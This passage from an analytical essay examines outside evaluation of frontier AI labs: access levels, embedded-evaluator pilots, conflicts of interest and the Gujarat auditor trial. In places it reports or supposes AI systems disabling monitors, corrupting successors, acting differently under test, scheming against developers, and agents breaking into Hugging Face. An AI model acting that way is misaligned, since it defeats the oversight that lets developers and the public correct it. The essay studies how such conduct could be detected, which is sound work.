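- Time: how many days the evaluator has, and how many questions it can put to the model.
- Publication: what the evaluator can say, and who can remove parts of it.

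Broad access for evaluators doesn't make up for a lack of freedom to publish, or vice versa. For example, an evaluator who can inspect everything but publish nothing gives the public no evidence.

### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The table shows what each of these, and access to records and staff, could contribute.

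| What the evaluator can use | A finding it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The released product only | Customers get right answers to about half of these questions | What the model can do without its safeguards, and anything that happened before release |
| Black box, before release, safeguards off | The model gives dangerous help when asked for it | Whether a low score is the most it can do |
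| The same, with written reasoning | The model got a low score because it refused, not because it lacked the ability | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Grey box | A harmful answer is possible, though too rare to appear in a few hundred tries | Whether further training would bring out more |
| White box | Fine-tuning does or doesn't bring out a hidden ability | How the company uses and monitors the model |
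| Records and staff | The developer ran 27 variants, or trained the model against its own grader | Whatever the records omit or the company held back |

Seeing a model's output probabilities helps evaluators because rare answers are hard to catch by sampling. If a model would answer "yes" to a question 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing a "yes". An evaluator who can read the probabilities sees the 1% after a single query.

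Time and query limits also affect what evaluators can find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator limited to 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5%. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can use only the commercial version of a model may face rate limits too tight for statistically meaningful results. More time also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a surprising test and debug their own software.

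The researchers combine these forms of access into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. They match the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code doesn't define in practical terms.

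With shared labels, press releases could use "AL1 review" instead of "independent review". But the levels describe tests of what a model can do, and many of the disputes of autumn 2026 were about what models had done inside a company and what evaluators could publish about it. A level from AL1 to AL3 doesn't settle what evaluators can publish.

More access helps evaluators refute a safety claim more than it helps them confirm one. A single transcript of a model disabling a monitor would disprove the claim that no model has ever tried to, but confirming that claim would require searching all of the company's internal use. If ten such transcripts exist and evaluators read a random tenth of the records, they have a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the company chose which tenth to hand over, nobody can calculate that chance.

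### From a few days of testing to embedded teams

In 2024 outside evaluators had little access to models before release, and the public tended to overestimate the evaluators' role. METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's research speed, explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Access grew in 2025, though unevenly. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final release candidates. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company said that such assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. But Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators generally still got days rather than weeks, and information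 they often couldn't verify. They note that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outside evaluators have come to review companies' documents as well as test their models. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, the company supplied unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In both reviews METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. This takes little effort, and every such review could do it.

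By September 2026, Apollo Research was arguing that testing a finished model was no longer enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

1. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor.
2. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, a point for which Apollo cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. A test of the model won't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.
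3. Models may recognise the test and behave differently in it.

Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so no test of that checkpoint could have caught it.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can look at training, internal use and monitoring as they happen. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

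### The terms of the autumn 2026 pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce described their terms in the most detail.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects further terms from Apollo's and OpenAI's announcements.

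| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints | A handful, including at least one internal-only model, with raw written reasoning |
| Records | Relevant training data, test results, records of training interventions, behaviour flagged by monitors | Selected tests, many transcripts from past runs, documents arguing that the models are safe |
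| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Nothing based on talks with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about internal-only models |
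| Reporting its own limits | Can explain what it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions | Will list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

Attestation is the requirement that OpenAI confirm what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs, or if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

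The rule has a sensible purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It will rarely matter for facts that show up in the records, but it matters much more for things that may not be written down, such as whether a team felt pressure to ignore a warning. In those cases, the company in effect decides whether the public hears the details.

Transluce's public report cannot include results on internal-only models. If Transluce found that a released model deceived users in 2% of cases and an internal-only model did so in 10%, it could publish only the 2% figure. Yet OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where Apollo argues some of the worst risks arise. Readers of the report will therefore learn about the quality of OpenAI's tests mainly from results on released models.

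Transluce will give all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This lets people with authority over the company act on findings the public can't read. It doesn't help a customer or a foreign government decide whether to rely on the model unless they also trust the committee.

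OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request from Transluce and approves the staff who will work on site. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

The other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI defined the run and METR's access to it, but METR sets its own priorities within those limits. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it does not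 amount to a fourth independent check.

Anthropic's embedded arrangement with METR offers a small team employee-like access and gives Anthropic a right to redact, so it is closer to the wording of the September pledges. Because of that right, readers still may not be able to check everything the evaluators know.

### Whether this is what the companies promised

Transluce writes that the access in its own pilot "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz concludes the same about the programme as a whole, but praises the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's willingness to admit them voluntarily. He reports that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's September pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim plausible.

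The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focus on the assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

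An employee hears about problems that nobody assigned them to look for, whereas an evaluator with a list of approved documents and people learns mostly about what is on the list. Von Arx said that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". If OpenAI has 27 variants on record and gives an evaluator the files for three, the evaluator might hear about the others from someone in the canteen, but wouldn't learn about them from the files.

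NPR also reported OpenAI's reply, which was that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That can be true even though the assessors have less access than employees.

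The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

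Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI meant to start with one part of one model's training and widen the access later. The published plan did divide Apollo's work into two stages. But the first stage was supposed to include more than one model and checkpoint, along with monitoring records, so this start would still be narrower than the announcement suggested.

The consequences for Apollo's conclusions are easier to judge. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence:

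1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. It never attempted to do so while the company used it internally.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, someone would detect the reasoning.

Access to one part of one model's training could provide evidence about the first claim for that part, and could turn up a counterexample to the second or fourth. It could not support the third, which concerns everything the model did in internal use. Nightingale likewise wrote in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

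The public learned of the dispute because Apollo Research spoke about the conditions of its work. Apollo calls the right to do so "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Without it, Apollo might have had to choose between leaving the project and publishing a report whose limits readers couldn't see. Chen's reaction suggests that using the right can put a company's goodwill at risk, and an evaluator that depends on that goodwill for its next request may hesitate to criticise the company in public.

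### Why developers set limits, and how critics answer

Developers have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could use the probabilities a model returns to work out details of its size and architecture. Someone who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters also learns how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

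Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and the employees who understand the systems well enough to help are usually busy with the next release. A longer evaluation might delay that release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage such risks. Companies let auditors read sensitive documents in a secure room, give them temporary accounts that expire, and log every file they open. An evaluator can also run some grey-box and white-box analyses through a controlled interface without holding a copy of the model's weights. Standard terms and a single contact person reduce the burden on staff. An ordinary reading room is ready for routine use, but some of the more ambitious technical tools are not, such as secure enclaves, which let two parties compute on data without revealing it to each other.

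They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often commission outside assessments that no law requires. That argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a limited review shows only that a limited review is worthwhile for it.

Safeguards such as a reading room can stop an evaluator from stealing a training method, but they can't stop rivals from learning the method from a published report. Limits on access and limits on publication therefore need separate justifications. A company may trust an evaluator enough to show it the evidence and still have a good reason to keep that evidence out of the report.

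A company may also want control over publication because it needs time to repair a fault before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four priority areas and seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix the problems found before publication. Security researchers have long accepted such delays. However, a delayed report may describe a fault that no longer exists, or reach the public after customers have decided whether to use the model. A fixed deadline would limit both problems.

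### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 1, 2026, after Altman's pledge but before the pilots began, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI said the three researchers violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later said that the dismissals followed an investigation, that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

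In an open letter on October 8, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the fired researchers disputed the claim that they had mishandled sensitive information. They also wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had previously been a normal part of the job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

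These public statements don't establish what the three shared or whether they had permission. If OpenAI's account is right, it had grounds to act, since a company that never enforced its confidentiality rules could hardly give outsiders access at all. Either way, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside safety group has reason to be careful with the next group, even if the contact is approved.

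That caution would bias what embedded evaluators hear. An approved employee may stick to facts already in the documents, and one who isn't on the list may not get in touch. An evaluator can't measure conversations that didn't happen, so a report that staff raised no concerns is weaker evidence than it would have been in September. OpenAI could help by promising in writing not to punish employees for what they tell an approved evaluator.

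### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

The published evidence alone supports part of the conclusion. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was a factor of 1.9, and the alternatives ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. All are above 1, so a reader who trusts the underlying benchmark data can conclude that progress has probably become faster, but not that its speed has doubled, because the range also includes a 50% increase.

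Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence to get from "faster" to "about twice as fast". That evidence presumably didn't point strongly away from a doubling, or METR would have settled on a different figure. But readers can't tell whether it made METR much more confident in that figure or was mixed and left the estimate unchanged.

The claim about the cause depends even more on trust. An index of benchmark scores measures how fast models improve but not why, and more staff or computing power could produce the same rise. METR had internal data on both, but readers who see only the scores have to rely largely on METR's word for the explanation.

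Redactions are a reason to suspect bad news only if the company is more likely to remove unfavourable evidence than favourable evidence. If Anthropic removes everything that would help a competitor, whatever it shows about risk, readers can't infer from a redaction whether the missing evidence was favourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider can't check how OpenAI applies that rule when evidence is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive.

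Redaction can also make the remaining evidence misleading. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence about whether a model is safe, of which six suggest a problem and four don't. The developer removes five of the six as trade secrets. The public report contains one piece that suggests a problem and four that don't, and a reader who weighed them without reading the evaluator's verdict would probably decide that the model was safe. The verdict took all ten pieces into account, so it is a better guide than the published evidence, as long as the evaluator was free to write it.

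When evaluators can describe the limits of their work, they turn a hidden assumption into a stated one. If Transluce reports that OpenAI declined three of its twelve requests, and that it therefore couldn't judge one of the company's tests, readers know which conclusion to discount. They still don't know what the missing material contained. An evaluator could tell them more by negotiating a substitute for each redaction, such as a range in place of an exact figure, or a statement of whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered its estimate.

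A second evaluator with full access could also check the first. If both saw the same redacted evidence about Anthropic and separately reached the same figure, readers would have less need to trust either one. Nobody has published such a check of METR's estimate. Anthropic has broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and a company's agreement with a finding about itself is some evidence for it, especially when the finding brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors may well have regarded faster progress as good news.

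## What makes an outside evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent if it has no reason to prefer one finding over another. This matters because readers who can't see redacted evidence have to rely on the evaluator's judgement of it. In the medical case, a reviewer who concludes that the true score is 40% should end up no better or worse off than one who confirms the 50%.

Independence is separate from access and from competence. A professor with no ties to the developer may be fully independent but have access only to the press release. Someone who left the developer's testing team last month knows where the weak points are, but may still own shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and describes independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or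 operationally. Few people meet both requirements. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small and close-knit.

A finding can become more or less welcome through several channels:

- Payment: the developer pays for the review and can take its business elsewhere next time.
- Equity: the evaluator or its staff own shares that would lose value after a bad finding.
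- Donors: the people who fund a charitable evaluator work for the developer or have invested in it.
- Past and future jobs: a reviewer used to work for the developer, or hopes to.
- Friendship and family: a bad finding would hurt someone the reviewer cares about.
- The wish to be invited back: the developer decides whether the evaluator gets access again.

Some financial ties to a lab are hard to end, even for people who want to. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell the equity she held from her time there and did not let her donate it. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it.

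Pressure on an evaluator can also work against the developer. An evaluator funded by a rival might welcome a bad result, and so might one whose donors give because they fear AI, since a run of reassuring findings could make its work look less necessary. Critics of METR worry about pressure in both directions. Curi reports complaints about its closeness to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people see advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

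A developer can also get a favourable review by choosing among evaluators who are all independent. Suppose five honest reviewers, using different methods, would estimate the true medical score at 38%, 41%, 44%, 47% and 50%. If the developer knows their earlier work, it can hire the one likely to give the highest estimate. Nobody influenced that reviewer, but the published score would be six points above the average of the five.

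### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt at a common rule is AEF-1, a standard and checklist published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules that readers are supposed to use to judge evaluators' independence.

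AEF-1 forbids the developer of the system under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. To help with disclosure, AEF-1 includes questions about matters such as equity stakes and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Apart from the ban on control, these provisions rely on disclosure, so an evaluator with a conflict can comply by disclosing it.

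The AI Evaluator Forum was firmer in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under its terms, embedded evaluators should not accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find, and frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

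Evaluators have made very different choices about funding. Apollo Research asks clients to pay a fair market price, reasoning that established industries pay their assessors (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Transluce permits paid evaluations under its *Independence and Transparency Policy* but had done none by November 2026.

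| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Refuses it | Allows it, with disclosure | Generally asks for it, never dependent on the outcome |
| Other money | No donations from employees of frontier companies | 38% of 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%) | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
| Free computing | Uses "significant free tokens" | Allows it, with disclosure | No rule in its published norms |
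| Staff with a conflict | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Excludes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it | Excludes anyone with a financial interest in the organisation |

Each funding arrangement prevents one kind of influence but allows another. Apollo's fee can't depend on the result of the current job, but a dissatisfied client can choose not to hire it again. METR avoids that problem but depends on donors. Transluce is unusually open about its donors, and the figures it gives are large.

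### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) attacks the structure behind these policies, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, an AI standards group. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

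Under METR's conflict policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network, and asks how people would feel about an evaluator of BP and Shell funded by a charity built on an oil fortune. This is a fair test of public confidence, the essay's stated subject, but it doesn't establish that any finding changed. Hedley's and Dattani's careers also raise different problems. Hedley's connects an evaluator to a developer, while Dattani's connects two evaluators, which mainly reduces the value of having one confirm the other.

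*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies five gaps in the AEF-1 standard, even though the standard runs to about 19 pages, compared with roughly one for the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

**Jobs.** AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. The journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman names three cases that fall into the gap:

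- One of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

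Bak-Coleman's source for the first case is METR's disclosure section, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required. The case is still the most troubling of the three, because a pending offer gives someone a reason to please the company now. A former employee may instead be biased against the company. Transluce's policy requires staff to report potential conflicts, but it automatically excludes only current employees of a developer, so it doesn't settle the Hewitt case. A 48-month disclosure rule would have informed readers of all three cases with very little effort.

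The ban on control applies only to the company under evaluation, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator of Anthropic. On American heart-disease guideline panels, a member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, AEF-1 would require disclosure of any stake Anthropic still holds, and nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's later letter partly closes this gap by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it might still allow a minority investment.

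The interests of family, friends and colleagues can compromise an evaluator's independence. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister before assessing the company. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this. Transluce's exclusion rule would also miss it, because the rule counts the interests of spouses, partners and dependants but not those of siblings or friends.

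It can be hard to decide whether an outside evaluator is independent, as the investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation soon afterwards. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that the investigator was married to a board member while doing the work, but it doesn't establish when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. Nothing in the report suggests that the prospect of a seat influenced the findings.

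AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage over an evaluator. For example, Transluce will probably write its report on the OpenAI pilot while it is still negotiating the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. An evaluator can disclose this pressure to readers, but disclosure doesn't reduce it.

AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's figures partly address this, but its policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave. The 38% figure therefore excludes any money from outside investors and from former employees who kept their shares. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies is stricter, but it doesn't expressly cover those two groups either. METR also receives money through pooled funds, including Longview's, and a reader would have to trace the original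 donors to those funds.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues on four grounds that METR is not a meaningful check.

The first conflict of interest, and for Gyges the most serious, is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would force many such people to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. This is weaker than the rules for auditors, and outsiders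 can't tell how many conflicts METR has reduced. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result, which would be more convincing than another policy.

The second objection is that METR is small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. This is a good objection, but to METR's capacity rather than its independence. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, who also do research and assess other companies. A team that small can investigate one well-defined question, such as how fast Anthropic is improving its models, but it can't watch everything the company does.

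The third factor in an evaluator's independence is money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is the main thing they sell. METR answers that it uses this access for evaluations, research and engineering. The amount METR would have to pay if a company ended the free access matters more, and METR's description of that amount as "significant" suggests that the loss would hurt.

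Gyges also describes a less direct connection between Anthropic and METR. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and later funded a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would go, but concedes that this can't be proved. These ties would bias METR's work only if the funders wanted leniency toward Anthropic and METR knew this and cared. Gyges offers no evidence for either condition.

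Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges ranks this last, but it may be the strongest of the four, because it holds even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic had still more power over some of METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an evaluator that could lose the whole report has a reason to soften it before the company reads it. The Forum's letter, published the month before, had called for full editorial control.

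People at METR accept part of this. METR said in 2024 that it wasn't an auditor. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She would rather companies publish the evidence than have readers depend on opaque judgement. That would also make the evaluator's independence less important.

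METR advertises base pay "competitive with top AI labs", so Gyges's smaller point about its staff being on "non-profit salaries" is doubtful. That pay should make a job offer from a lab less tempting, although it may not match the value of the lab's shares.

METR has also published conclusions that a captive evaluator might have avoided. For example, its review found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold by July. This is only modest evidence of independence, because investors may have welcomed the finding and METR agreed with Anthropic in the same review that the catastrophic risk was low. Gyges is right that METR can't do a bank supervisor's job. But METR has told the public things that Anthropic's own reports left out, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that it is no meaningful check at all.

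### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

None of these arguments measures how much an evaluator's incentives change what it reports. The best evidence comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made these changes:

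1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, a procedure known as a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers measured the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one, so the difference can't be explained by the new system having more honest auditors. Pollution from the factories in the new system also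 fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

The trial shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can matter a great deal, even when the auditors stay the same. That supports Bak-Coleman's decision to criticise structures rather than individuals. The trial doesn't show which change was responsible, because the first three were introduced together. Anyone who copies only the central fund is therefore guessing that the change in payment was the important one.

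The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. The old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt, while nobody has found fabricated results among the AI evaluators discussed here. Many of them also take no fee from the developer, so they already lack the financial tie that the trial removed. But developers still choose who reviews them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessment "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum (2025)).

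Back-checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation. A second technician can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. But as Cotra notes, there is no settled method for judging whether a model is likely to subvert its developer. Narrower findings are easier to repeat, such as how many of the 1,000 medical answers were right, or whether a monitor was running in a given week.

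### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* makes the proposal most like Gujarat's central pool, with frontier companies paying into a common AI Assessment Fund. A company unhappy with one report could no longer punish the evaluator by withholding a fee. But the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies under assessment, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. Although these companies compete, they might all prefer evaluators who don't cause trouble. The fund would need rules that stop its contributors from deciding who gets the grants.

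The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give the job of choosing evaluators to an independent body that also accredits and funds them. It objects that safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. A clearinghouse could end companies' control over who tests them, provided they had to accept whoever it sent, since a right to decline would let them keep influencing the choice.

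Random assignment would prevent a developer from hiring the most lenient of five honest reviewers. In the medical example, a reviewer drawn by lot would give 44% on average instead of 50%. Random assignment is harder in AI, which has a handful of evaluators with different skills, than in Gujarat, where many auditors could all do the same job. A lottery that sent a biosecurity group to study a model's internals would make the evaluation more independent but less competent. Drawing lots within each speciality is more realistic, though with only two or three candidates, a company could still build favourable relationships with all of them.

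Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, according to Curi. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would have just as much reason to exaggerate them, and developers would be reluctant to show a rival anything.

The remaining option is to use public employees. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the law made their presence compulsory, a company couldn't choose, pay or remove them, which would meet Gyges's last objection and end the evaluators' wish to be invited back. They could still hope for a job at the company, which might pay far more than the civil service, so the law would need a waiting period before evaluators could join a firm they had inspected.

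A government may also be biased, either against a finding that delays a release because it wants its companies to beat foreign rivals, or in favor of one because it dislikes the company involved. Public evaluators therefore need some protection from the governments that employ them, and a second opinion from a nonprofit would still be useful. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it, so at least the next round of assessments will run on terms the companies have agreed to.

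## How a grader can itself be checked

An evaluator that no company chose or paid would still need a grader, and that grader could be wrong. A sceptic might conclude that nobody can ever verify an evaluation:

1. To verify a result, someone has to check the grader that produced it.
2. The checker can be wrong too, so someone has to check the checker.
3. A check adds no support until someone has verified the checker.
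4. The chain of checkers never ends, so nobody can verify any result.

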